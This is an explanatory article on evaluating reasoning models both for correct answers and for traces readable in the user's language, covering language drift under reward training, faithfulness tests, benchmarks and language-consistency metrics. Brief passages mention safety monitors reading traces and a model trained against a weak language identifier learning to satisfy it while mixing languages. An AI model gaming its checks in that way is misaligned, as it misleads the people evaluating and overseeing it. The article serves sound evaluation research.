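# Evaluating reasoning models on both correct answers and readable reasoning in the user's language

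## What a reasoning trace is and why a correct answer is not enough

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, runs from a few lines to many thousands of words. Developers usually judge these models by the share of final answers that are correct. That figure doesn't measure whether users can read the trace, which is often in English or Chinese whatever the language of the question. An evaluation of readable reasoning therefore scores the trace as well as the answer.

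Suppose a parent in Thessaloniki asks a model: «Ένα μπουκάλι σιρόπι περιέχει 150 ml. Το παιδί παίρνει 5 ml τρεις φορές την ημέρα. Για πόσες ημέρες φτάνει;» (A bottle of syrup holds 150 ml. The child takes 5 ml three times a day. How many days does it last?) The model's trace is in English, "5 ml three times a day is 15 ml a day, and 150 / 15 = 10", and its answer is in Greek, «Φτάνει για 10 ημέρες» (it lasts 10 days). Because the answer is correct and in Greek, a benchmark that compares answers with a key gives it full marks. But a parent who reads no English cannot check that the model took "three times a day" into account. If the model gets a dose wrong, she will have no explanation she can read to find the mistake.

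The target language is the language the evaluation requires the trace to be in, usually the language of the question. Here it is Greek. A trace in the target language is on-language, and a trace wholly or largely in another language is off-language. The syrup trace is a typical off-language trace. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that traces from several open models were almost always in English, even when the answer was in the language of the question. Off-language traces can also mix languages. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) examined 1,000 traces that models without Greek fine-tuning produced for Greek questions. None was in Greek, only 4.2% were in pure English, and most were in English with some Greek mixed in.

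### Why traces drift into English or Chinese

Training text is part of the explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) attributes its reasoning model's mixed-language traces to a base model trained mainly on English and Chinese text. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same two languages in the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When the model was given competition mathematics problems in French and told to think in French, about 97% of its traces were in English. With Japanese problems and an instruction to think in Japanese, about 80% were in Chinese and 9% in Japanese.

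Later fine-tuning on worked examples also pushes a model toward reasoning in English if the examples are in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1, a model fine-tuned on English traces, wrote at least 92.5% of its sentences purely in English for every question language examined. When s1 mixed languages, it mostly quoted a phrase from the question and then reasoned about it in English.

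The other part of the explanation is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples answers and receives a reward when an automatic check finds them correct. The check may compare a number with the known solution or run a program against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used a fixed reward for a verified answer and zero for anything else. In DeepSeek-AI's version, the model writes 16 responses to each question. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the text of above-average responses more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model trained this way, received rewards for correct answers and for using tags to separate the trace from the answer, but neither reward depended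 on the content of the trace. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Rewarding only correct answers can still change the language of a model's traces. Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a Ukrainian question, eight with Ukrainian traces and eight with English ones, and two of the Ukrainian group and six of the English group reach the right answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response a score of +1 and each wrong one −1. The scores add up to −4 for the Ukrainian traces and +4 for the English ones, so the update makes English more likely, and the next batch of samples will tend to contain more English traces.

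*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a similar case. After Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, was trained on grade-school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian, its accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%, while the Ukrainian share of the words in its output fell from about 83% to 0.3%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same training stayed at 99.3% Ukrainian. In Thai the results were reversed, with Qwen falling to 8.3% Thai and Llama staying at 84.1%. The Qwen model kept its Korean at 94% when trained on easy problems, but dropped to 14.5% when harder ones were added. The base model, the language and the tasks all affect the outcome, so an evaluator has to measure the trace language and cannot infer it from the training method.

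Mixing is a milder form of the same thing, in which a trace stays mostly in one language but switches briefly to another. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured it in successive releases of one model family, using 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. The base model switched language on 14.8% of problems. After fine-tuning on human-curated responses and human preferences, which favour text in one language, the figure was 8.8%. In QwQ-32B-Preview, a release trained with verifiable rewards, it was 77.4%, although only about 4% of the tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) were in the other language.

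The releases differ in more than one training stage, so this comparison alone cannot show that the reward caused the mixing. Li and colleagues provide better evidence from another model, in which mixing increased with the number of training steps and mixed responses scored higher than single-language responses in the same group. DeepSeek-AI described language mixing as a problem in R1-Zero that R1 fixed, but Li and colleagues found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1. They suggest this may be because their decoding method always picks the most probable next token.

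Accuracy rewards do not always stop a model from reasoning in the user's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied such a reward to a model they had already fine-tuned to reason in Greek, and 98.2% of its traces stayed in Greek. A plausible explanation is that the reward can only amplify what the model already samples, and that after fine-tuning the model sampled very little English.

### Four properties of a trace

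Language consistency, which some papers call "language fidelity", is the degree to which a trace or answer stays in the target language. It depends only on the text, not on the reader.

A trace is legible if its intended reader, given their languages and expertise, can follow it without outside help. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) treats the language requirement as part of legibility, so a clear German trace for an English question scores 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. This is reasonable if the aim is a single warning signal, but it hides too much in a multilingual evaluation, because a 0 could mean either good German or gibberish, which need quite different remedies.

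Coverage is whether the trace contains the steps needed to reach the final answer, even if a given reader can't understand them. Emmons and colleagues, for example, give that same German trace 4 out of 4 for coverage.

Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. It is the hardest of the four to establish, and Emmons and colleagues leave it out of their measure, arguing that nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Reading the trace more closely does not help. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a chain of steps that agrees perfectly with the answer may still be an explanation after the fact. To find out, an evaluator has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In the syrup example, the evaluator could replace "15 ml a day" with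 "30 ml a day" and let the model continue from there. If the answer drops from 10 days to 5, it depended on that step. If it stays at 10, the model probably got the number some other way, or it silently corrected the planted error, which looks the same from outside.

The traces below are invented examples for the syrup question. Each has one property but lacks another that people often confuse with it.

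| The trace has | but lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Legibility | «Σιρόπι δεκαπέντε, άρα μπουκάλι τρεις, ημέρα δέκα.» ("Syrup fifteen, so bottle three, day ten.") All Greek, and nobody can follow it. |
| Legibility | Language consistency | The English trace, in front of a Greek pharmacist who reads English easily. |
| Legibility | Coverage | «150 / 15 = 10, άρα δέκα ημέρες.» ("150 / 15 = 10, so ten days.") Clear, with no word on where the 15 comes from. |
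| Coverage | Legibility | A complete derivation in German, in front of a parent who knows no German. |
| Coverage | Faithfulness | Every step of the calculation, set out to justify a "10" that the model copied from a solution left in the prompt. |
| Faithfulness | Coverage | «5 × 3 = 15», after which the model does the division without writing it down. |
| Language consistency | Faithfulness | A fluent Greek trace that plays no part in producing the answer: without it, the model still answers 10. |
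| Faithfulness | Language consistency | An English trace that carries the calculation: with a different number in it, the answer changes. |

The fluent Greek trace that has no effect on the answer deserves the most suspicion, because a careless evaluation would reward it. It reads well and passes a language check, but the parent can't rely on it to learn how the model arrived at 10.

### Who needs to read the trace

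The parent with the syrup is the clearest example of a user who needs to read the trace. Qi and colleagues argue that users may find a trace useful for oversight only if it is in their own language, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a trace in another language as reasoning that a user cannot "read, audit, or correct". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assume, without testing it, that users very likely prefer to inspect reasoning in the language of their question. Other readers have needs that don't depend on preference. A teacher using a model to show pupils how to solve an equation wants the steps more than the solution. An auditor reviewing a decision on a benefit claim has to see the grounds for it.

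Safety monitors read traces for signs that a model is about to cause harm, such as a stated plan to trick a user into giving it control of a computer. Emmons and colleagues assume that the first person to see such a line is whoever wrote the prompt, and they treat an unexpected change of language as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. They concede that this might not hold for translation tasks, or where a model does most of its reasoning in one dominant language. Some developers also treat language switching as a defect. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, and MAI-Thinking-1 were both trained with rewards meant to suppress it, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026).

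People who accept a correct answer with a trace in any language have a decent case, based mostly on accuracy. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. When Li and colleagues blocked every English token in the responses to Chinese problems, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 points. Someone who needs a number and can check it another way loses nothing if the trace is in English. A translation program can also turn the trace into Greek, though the reader then depends on the translation as well as the model.

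However, the accuracy argument for reasoning in English has exceptions. The model must first translate the question, and *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* traced some wrong answers to translation errors. On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, Li and colleagues got better results by forcing the model to reason in Chinese.

The trace is useful even to an evaluator who cares only about answers, because it helps show what the answer score measures. Skorobogat and colleagues compared six variants of open models on a translated mathematics benchmark and on an English one, and the two rankings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94). Six is a small sample, but if a model reasons in English anyway, a higher score on a Greek mathematics test may show that it is better at mathematics without showing anything about its Greek.

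### The order of steps in an evaluation

The order of the steps matters because the early ones determine what the later numbers mean. For example, legibility can't be scored until someone has decided who the reader is.

1. Choose the reader, the target language, the tasks and the prompts.
2. Run the model, store each trace separately from its answer, and check the answers.
3. Measure language consistency with a language identifier, a program that assigns a language to a piece of text.
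4. Grade legibility and coverage, using human readers, a model judge (a language model with a prompt to grade traces against a rubric), or both.
5. Test faithfulness by altering or cutting traces and watching whether the answers change.
6. Measure the accuracy cost: the accuracy lost when the same model solves the same items with on-language traces instead of traces in the language it would choose.
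7. Combine the results. The simplest combination is the joint score, the share of items on which the answer is correct and the response is also on-language.
8. Decide whether the intended use calls for readable traces first or for the highest accuracy.

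## Choosing the reader, the tasks and the prompts

The intended reader of the trace determines the target language, which in turn determines the prompts, the graders and what counts as a failure. For an ordinary user, such as the parent asking about the syrup, the target language is the language of the question.

A bilingual professional, such as a Greek pharmacist who reads English easily, can check a reasoning trace in either language, so the evaluator can accept both and focus on grading legibility. The evaluator may want to confirm that such readers can follow technical English, since someone who handles English email every day may still struggle with an English proof.

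A developer's monitoring team reads traces from other people's prompts, in many languages. If the team works in English, its target language is English even when the question is in Greek, so a trace that suits the parent is off-language for the team. Emmons and colleagues assume that the first reader is whoever wrote the prompt, which isn't true here. An evaluator serving both readers can score the same traces against each target language, but should report the two scores separately because their average would apply to neither reader.

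### What the tasks must offer

Every language should get the same questions. Otherwise a lower score in Swahili may only mean that the Swahili questions were harder. The questions should also cover several levels of difficulty, because some models stay in the target language on easy questions but switch out of it on hard ones.

Items also have to be hard enough that the model needs to write its reasoning down. One way to check is to run each item with the trace switched off and drop the ones the model still gets right. Older multilingual sets tend to fail this test. *MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes MGSM, a widely used set of 250 grade-school arithmetic problems in ten languages, as too easy for current models and notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 91.6 on it. Items can also be too hard. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025)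 left out the hardest level of one benchmark because accuracy was so low in every language that comparisons between languages were meaningless. Stronger models have appeared since, so a short pilot run on the model under test is a better guide to difficulty than published scores.

Most multilingual reasoning benchmarks consist of maths problems, largely because a program can check a numerical answer in any language. But formulas look much the same in Greek and English, so a mathematical reasoning trace uses less of the language than an argument about a tenancy agreement would. An evaluation for general users also needs some non-mathematical problems.

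The evaluation also needs some items specific to the places where the language is spoken, which translation from English will not supply. For Greek, one could be a question about how many working days there are in Thessaloniki in the last week of October, which depends on knowing that the 26th is a local holiday and the 28th a national one. Local items have no counterpart in other languages, so they can't be used to test whether a model is better in Greek than in Thai, but they can be used to test whether the same model does better on the same Greek items when it reasons in English.

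### PolyMath, MMATH and MMLU-ProX

Three benchmarks meet many of these needs. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a benchmark by Luo and colleagues cover mathematics, and *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 disciplines, including law.

| Benchmark | Questions per language | Languages | Content | Draft translation | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath | 500 | 18 | Mathematics, in four levels of 125 | Mostly GPT-4o | Language experts corrected the drafts |
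| MMATH | 374 | 10 | Mathematics, school to competition level | GPT-4, then revisions by three models | Reviewers went through every item and changed 3% |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,829 (658 in the lite version) | 29 | Multiple choice, up to ten options | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Translators rated a sample in 15 languages |

PolyMath is the best suited to studying difficulty. Its low level comes from MGSM, its medium level from university exercises, entrance examinations and easier competitions, its high level from contests such as AIME, and its top level mostly from Olympiads. The levels also differ in how much of their text is words rather than formulas: 97.4% at the low level, 43.5% at the medium level and about 55% at the two higher levels. PolyMath's headline score also gives a top-level problem eight times the weight of a low-level one, so an evaluator interested in language should report each level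 separately.

MMATH is smaller and less balanced, with 311 of its 374 problems coming from the English set MATH-500. Luo and colleagues average the scores of the source sets instead of averaging over all problems, so each of the 15 AIME 2025 problems affects the overall score far more than a MATH-500 problem does. They kept only MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, because an answer such as a name can have several correct translations.

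Machine translation is a weakness of all three. Experts who reviewed GPT-4o's drafts of the top-level problems for Wang and colleagues found content errors in 0.8% of the French ones and 20% of the Swahili and Thai ones. They corrected these errors, but an evaluator who uses a model's translations unchecked would keep them. MMATH's reviewers changed 3% of items. Earlier revisions by three models may have removed most errors, or the reviewers may have missed some. Only the reviewer for Chinese is listed as a native speaker, and the one for Spanish had an upper-intermediate certificate. For MMLU-ProX, professional translators rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages. The average ratings for accuracy, fluency and completeness were above 4 out of 5 after the Yoruba law questions were retranslated. Models checked the other 13 translations, and humans reviewed only the issues those models flagged.

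None of the three includes Greek, so someone evaluating a model for the parent in Thessaloniki would have to translate the items. Wang and colleagues' experts corrected about eight problems an hour. At that rate, 500 problems would take one person more than 60 hours. Much of the source material has also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on it. Researchers still use both mathematics sets, PolyMath and MMATH. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in many languages, tests on both.

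### Harder questions and the language of the trace

*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on difficulty. Shafique and Marchisio ran eight open models on all four levels of PolyMath in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu, repeating each run with three random seeds. Each prompt contained the question, an instruction in the same language to think and answer in that language, and a note on how to format the answer. They split each response into trace and answer and calculated the share of each that was in the requested language. Only five of the models write a separate trace, so the other three have only answer scores.

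When either share falls by at least 30 percentage points from one level to the next, Shafique and Marchisio call the drop a "language consistency breakdown effect". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had breakdowns in five of the eight languages, in both its traces and its answers. The table gives its results in three of those languages at the low and medium levels.

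| Language | Accuracy, low to medium | On-language traces, low to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% to 50.9% | 97.9% to 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% to 35.7% | 89.9% to 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% to 41.9% | 99.2% to 11.7% |

Accuracy rose on the harder problems, where one would expect it to fall, while the model almost stopped reasoning in the user's language. The share of on-language answers in Bengali fell just as far, from 98.1% to 0.5%. Judged by accuracy alone, the model coped well with medium-level Bengali problems, but a Bengali reader could have followed almost none of its traces.

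Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems because it switched to a language it reasons in better. That is plausible, but the low and medium levels contain different problems, and the medium ones have far fewer words. A model that reads Swahili badly would do worse on word problems than on formulas, whatever language it reasoned in, and 4.5% on grade-school arithmetic looks like a failure to understand the questions. Having fewer words could also explain part of the language switch, since a medium-level prompt contains less Bengali for the model to continue from.

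The Bengali rise in accuracy is also too small to mean much by itself. With 125 problems at each level, a difference of less than about 12 points could easily come from the choice of problems. The rises in Swahili and Telugu are much larger than that, as is the drop in on-language traces in all three languages.

A model can have no breakdowns and still reason in a language the user can't read. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had no breakdowns in any language, but 0% of its traces for Arabic questions were in Arabic at every level. At the top level, more than 90% of its answers were in the right language in all eight cases, so checking only the answers would have missed the problem. OLMo-3-7B-Think had no breakdowns in its traces either, because most were in the wrong language to begin with (11.3% of its traces for Chinese questions were in Chinese). Its answers to Chinese questions did break down,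 with the share in Chinese falling from 77.6% at the low level to 13.9% at the medium level.

The decline was milder in the DeepSeek model's Russian traces, which fell gradually from 97.1% on-language at the low difficulty level to 86.7% at the top one. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept nearly all its English traces in English while its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%, so difficulty doesn't make a model switch from a language it already favours. The three models without separate traces had no breakdowns in their answers.

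Shafique and Marchisio also tested compressed copies of three models, with each weight stored in four bits to save memory. When OLMo was tested in Chinese, one compression method raised the share of its reasoning traces written in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2%. But when the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was tested in Russian, the same method cut the share written in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4%. An evaluator should therefore test the exact version that people will use. The models are all open and fairly small, and the tasks are all mathematical, so the results may not carry over to large commercial systems or other subjects.

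### Prompting conditions

In the simplest condition, free choice, the evaluator writes the whole prompt in the target language, including the instructions around the question, and doesn't mention what language to think in. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts written in one language throughout with prompts that put English instructions around questions in other languages. On a general-knowledge test, the English instructions lowered the share of Qwen-3-32B's responses in the intended language from 45.2% to 8.4%, even though its accuracy rose. An evaluator who translates the questions but leaves a standard English template in place will make the model look worse at keeping to the user's language than it is.

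The next stronger method is to instruct the model to think in the target language. A real user might type something similar, but models often ignore such instructions, as in Qi and colleagues' French test. Shafique and Marchisio call their prompts "forced", although they used only an instruction.

The evaluator can force the language more firmly by writing the beginning of the trace, directly after the marker that opens it, and letting the model continue. This text can be a short opening phrase, such as «Λοιπόν, ας δούμε» ("Well, let's see") for the syrup question, or a restatement of the whole question in Greek. Luo and colleagues took their opening phrases from traces the models had written in each language. The table gives the share of traces in the language of the question, averaged over MMATH's ten languages.

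| Condition | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 45.3% | 40.1% | 57.5% |
| Instruction to think in English and answer in the user's language | 56.5% | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| Forced opening phrase | 75.6% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Restated question | 81.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Inserting a few words at the start of the trace kept the two larger models reasoning almost entirely in the user's language, with some loss of accuracy. The smallest model still drifted into another language in about a fifth to a quarter of its traces, so evaluators have to check the language of the traces even after forcing it. The check should exclude the inserted text, because a question restated in Greek could make a short English trace look partly Greek.

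The instruction in the second row is useful for readers like the pharmacist, who accept an English trace but want a Greek answer. With it, the share of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers in the user's language rose from 45.1% to 74.6%. Letting the model choose its reasoning language is less reliable. When Shafique and Marchisio did that while still asking for answers in the target language, two small models gave fewer than 90% of their answers in that language at the top level, one in six of the eight languages and the other in seven.

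An evaluation needs at least one condition where the model is free to choose its reasoning language and one where the language is forced. Lim, Tjhi and Chieu (2026), in *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages*, show what goes wrong when models are only instructed to reason in a given language. They gave models AIME 2025 problems in English, Chinese and five languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai and Vietnamese, and told them to reason in the language of the prompt. They scored the same responses in two ways. Any-CoT counts a correct answer whatever language the trace is in, while Target-CoT counts it only if the trace is also in the target language.

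Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 83.3% of the problems in at least one of five attempts under Any-CoT scoring, and 21.4% under Target-CoT scoring. Target-CoT scores also vary widely between languages. Their standard deviation is 37 points, about what one would see if the model did well in English and Chinese and scored close to zero in the other five languages.

The 62-point gap shows that the model usually ignored the instruction, but not how well it would have done if it had complied. If the model solves a Thai problem with an English trace, Target-CoT counts that as a failure and doesn't measure whether the model could have solved the problem by reasoning in Thai. To find out, the evaluator has to force a Thai trace and compare accuracy with a free run on the same problems. The evaluator needs the free run anyway, because it shows what users will get if they simply ask a question.

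Splitting one free run into on-language and off-language traces is not a substitute, because the two groups contain different problems, and the model may have stayed in the user's language mainly on the easy ones. Sometimes one group is empty, as when Luo and colleagues tried such a split and found no Spanish or French traces from QwQ-32B to compare.

### Token limits

Every run has a maximum length in tokens, and the same limit can leave less room for reasoning in one language than in another. Many tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split Telugu or Greek words into more pieces than English ones. Suppose the same reasoning takes 20,000 tokens in English and 40,000 in Telugu. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, which Luo and colleagues used, the English run finishes and the Telugu run stops before it reaches an answer. The evaluator would then record a reasoning failure when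 the model had only run out of tokens.

Shafique and Marchisio doubled that limit to 65,536 for this reason, and Lim and colleagues allowed 81,920. How many tokens a language needs depends on the tokenizer. With Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, Wang and colleagues found that low-level PolyMath problems averaged 72 tokens, with a standard deviation of only about 9 across languages.

The evaluator should report the share of runs that hit the limit for each language and condition, and raise the limit if the shares differ much. It also helps to look at how the answer checker treats unfinished responses. Luo and colleagues' checker takes the last number in a response when it finds no marked answer, so an unfinished response could get credit for an intermediate result that happens to match the correct answer.

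### Raw traces and summaries

All of this assumes the evaluator can read the trace. That is easy with open models, because the evaluator runs them and keeps all their output. But by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were showing summaries instead of raw traces for at least some of their reasoning models. These policies vary by product and can change with a new release, so the evaluator should check the current documentation for the exact model version. Published results reflect this difference in access. Luo and colleagues report answer accuracy for OpenAI's o3-mini, the most accurate model they tested, but they report trace language only for open models.

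A summary is still worth evaluating when the reader is a user, because it is all the user will see. The parent could check a clear Greek summary of the syrup calculation. But the trace behind that summary may be in English, and the summary may leave out a wrong turn or hide a missing step. Scores for a summary's language, legibility and coverage should be labelled as summary scores, and the evaluator shouldn't compare them with scores for another model's raw traces. A summary is even weaker evidence of faithfulness than a raw trace, because it rewrites the text the model produced while working on the problem.

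Limited access also restricts the prompting conditions. To start the model's reasoning with a Greek phrase, the evaluator has to be able to write into the trace, and a service that hides the trace may not allow that. The evaluator can then only let the model choose its reasoning language or instruct it to use Greek. The results will show how the model responds to being asked for Greek reasoning, but not how well it can reason in Greek.

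## Measuring which language a trace is in

An evaluation produces thousands of traces, many of which mix languages, so the evaluator needs a program to label the languages and a rule for turning the labels into a verdict. The problem is older than reasoning models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), Marchisio and colleagues called replies in a language the user hadn't asked for "language confusion", and distinguished replies entirely in the wrong language from those with a stray line or word. Traces raise the same difficulties, but they are longer and full of formulas.

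### From raw output to a verdict

The evaluator first separates the trace from the answer, because even one line of the answer can change the result. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told a model to reason in English about Greek questions, they counted 44.8% of its traces as English. After removing the Greek answer line that their prompt required, they counted 49.5%.

Models mark the boundary between trace and answer in different ways, and a script written for one format can misread another without raising an error. Gpt-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, writes a trace even with reasoning switched off. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's script looked for a trace only when they had asked for one, so it scored the trace and the answer as a single text. In another run, a default setting turned reasoning off, so four hours on four GPUs produced answers without traces, saved under a filename that labeled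 them as having traces. Counting empty traces and reading a few outputs from each model would reveal both mistakes.

The next step is to strip out formulas, code and links. These contain Latin letters in any language, so a Greek proof full of mathematical notation can look half English. Stripping can also remove too much, since it deletes any English sentences inside a code block. The evaluator should record how much text stripping removes from each trace and read the traces that lose the most.

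The evaluator then splits the remaining text into parts, usually sentences or lines. A language identifier labels each part, typically by comparing its letter sequences with those common in each language. Researchers use identifiers such as langdetect and GlotLID for traces. A part with no words left after the stripping, such as a line of algebra, gets the label "no language". If the target language has its own script, as Greek does, the evaluator can count letters instead of using an identifier. The evaluator then combines the labels or counts into one figure per trace and, if a verdict is needed, compares that figure with a threshold.

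### Four measures

The bluntest measure is a yes/no verdict on the whole response. Let L be the target language and D(x) the set of languages that the identifier detects in a text x. Then:

V = 1 if D(trace) = {L} and D(answer) = {L}; otherwise V = 0

*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, which tests the trace and the answer separately and requires both to pass. An evaluator who only wants to judge the trace can drop the answer test.

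The script share is the proportion of letters that belong to the target script. With a for the number of letters in that script and b for the number in all other scripts:

C = a / (a + b)

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a version for Greek in which b counts only Latin letters. This ignores Chinese characters, so a trace half in Greek and half in Chinese would score 1. For models that tend to switch to Chinese, b should include Chinese characters. Even then, the measure understates how much of the trace is in Chinese, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than Greek to say the same thing.

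The step share counts steps instead of letters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, define it with language-free steps left out. With p for the number of steps in the target language and q for the number in other languages:

S = p / (p + q)

If a trace contains no words at all, the denominator is zero and they leave the trace out of the average.

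The switch rate measures how often the language changes. Let n be the number of sentences that contain words, and k the number of times such a sentence is in a different language from the one before it. Then:

W = 100 × k / n

Unlike the other measures, the switch rate W doesn't depend on the target language. If the target is Greek, a trace entirely in English has no switches and scores 0, the same as one entirely in Greek. W can therefore only be interpreted alongside one of the shares.

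### One trace, four measures

Here is an invented trace for the syrup question. The letter counts exclude numbers and the x in step 4, which the evaluator removes because it treats them as mathematics.

| Step | Text | Label | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | «Πρέπει να βρω για πόσες ημέρες φτάνει το σιρόπι.» (I need to find how many days the syrup lasts.) | Greek | 39 |
| 2 | «Το παιδί παίρνει την ίδια δόση τρεις φορές την ημέρα.» (The child takes the same dose three times a day.) | Greek | 43 |
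| 3 | "That makes 15 a day." | English | 13 |
| 4 | «Έστω x οι ημέρες μέχρι να αδειάσει το μπουκάλι.» (Let x be the days until the bottle is empty.) | Greek | 37 |
| 5 | 15x = 150, x = 10 | No language | 0 |
| 6 | «Το αποτέλεσμα είναι ακέραιος αριθμός, άρα δεν περισσεύει σιρόπι.» (The result is a whole number, so no syrup is left over.) | Greek | 54 |
| 7 | "Let me check." | English | 10 |
| 8 | «Σε δέκα ημέρες το παιδί παίρνει τριάντα δόσεις.» (In ten days the child takes thirty doses.) | Greek | 39 |
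| 9 | «Οι τριάντα δόσεις αδειάζουν ακριβώς το μπουκάλι.» (The thirty doses empty the bottle exactly.) | Greek | 41 |
| 10 | «Επομένως το σιρόπι φτάνει για δέκα ημέρες.» (So the syrup lasts ten days.) | Greek | 35 |

The Greek steps contain 288 letters and the English ones 23, so the script share is 288 / 311, or 92.6%. Seven of the nine steps with words are Greek, which gives a step share of 77.8%. The language changes four times, into English and back twice, so the switch rate is 100 × 4 / 9, or 44.4. The yes/no verdict is applied here to the trace alone and depends on whether the identifier detects the English.

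| Measure | Value | A rule the trace passes | A rule it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | 1 or 0 | One language detected, by an identifier that reports only Greek | One language detected, by an identifier that reports Greek and English |
| Script share | 92.6% | More than 80%, or at least 90% | At least 95% |
| Step share | 77.8% | At least 75% | At least 80%, or at least 90% |
| Switches per 100 sentences | 44.4 | At most 50 | None |

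At the same 90% threshold, the trace passes when measured by letters but fails when measured by steps. The two English steps are short, so they make up 22% of the steps but only 7% of the letters. If step 7 were a long English check of 150 letters, the script share would drop to 63.9%, while the step share would stay the same.

Counting the algebra in step 5 as Greek would raise the step share to 80%, and counting it as off-language would lower it to 70%. In a trace that is mostly equations, this choice could determine the result.

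If the two English steps were adjacent, the switch rate would halve to 22.2 and the two shares would not change. None of the measures accounts for which steps the reader needs. The parent can do without "Let me check", but "That makes 15 a day" is the only step that gives the daily amount in words.

### Published rules and thresholds

Researchers use quite different rules, so a language consistency of 90% in one paper may not mean the same as 90% in another.

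| Source | What gets a label or count | Rule for an on-language trace | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The whole trace | Only the target language detected | langdetect |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Each line | At least 90% of lines with words in the target language | langdetect |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Each letter | At least 0.9 of Greek and Latin letters are Greek | Letter count |
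| Zhao and colleagues | Each sentence | None; they report the share of text in the target language | GlotLID |

*Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes language consistency as the proportion of responses in the target language. That definition alone doesn't specify how much stray English a response may contain.

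The one-language rule can be the most lenient in practice, even though it looks the strictest. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran langdetect on a Thai response that was full of English and Chinese words, some in the middle of Thai sentences. It returned only Thai, with a probability of 0.9999995. The model that wrote the response had been trained with a reward based on the one-language rule, and models can learn to satisfy a weak identifier. The rule only works if the identifier reports languages other than the main one, which an evaluator can test by inserting English sentences into a Thai text and running the identifier on it.

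The threshold can also change which model scores highest. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared three methods of training a model to reason in the user's language, including their own method and their reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' method. They counted the responses that had both a correct answer and a step share above a threshold.

| Training method | Threshold of 80% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
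| Zhang and colleagues' method | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' method | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| Reward for a response in the target language | 31.6% | 27.2% |

Zhang and colleagues' method ranks first when the threshold is 80% and last when it is 95%. Wang, Liu and colleagues have an interest in the stricter threshold because it favours their own method. They use 90% for their main results, arguing that it tolerates stray words and errors by the language identifier while still requiring the trace to be, for practical purposes, in the target language. That seems reasonable, but an evaluator should also report results at 80% and 95% so readers can see whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

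An average alone doesn't show how off-language text is distributed across traces. An average share of 90% could mean that every trace is one-tenth English, or that nine traces in ten are perfect and the tenth is all English. In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests on French problems, a small model trained with Zhang and colleagues' method had an average step share of 80.4%. It answered 36.5% of the problems correctly, but only 10.1% both correctly and with a step share of at least 90%. So roughly seven in ten of its correct answers came with a trace that fell below that threshold.

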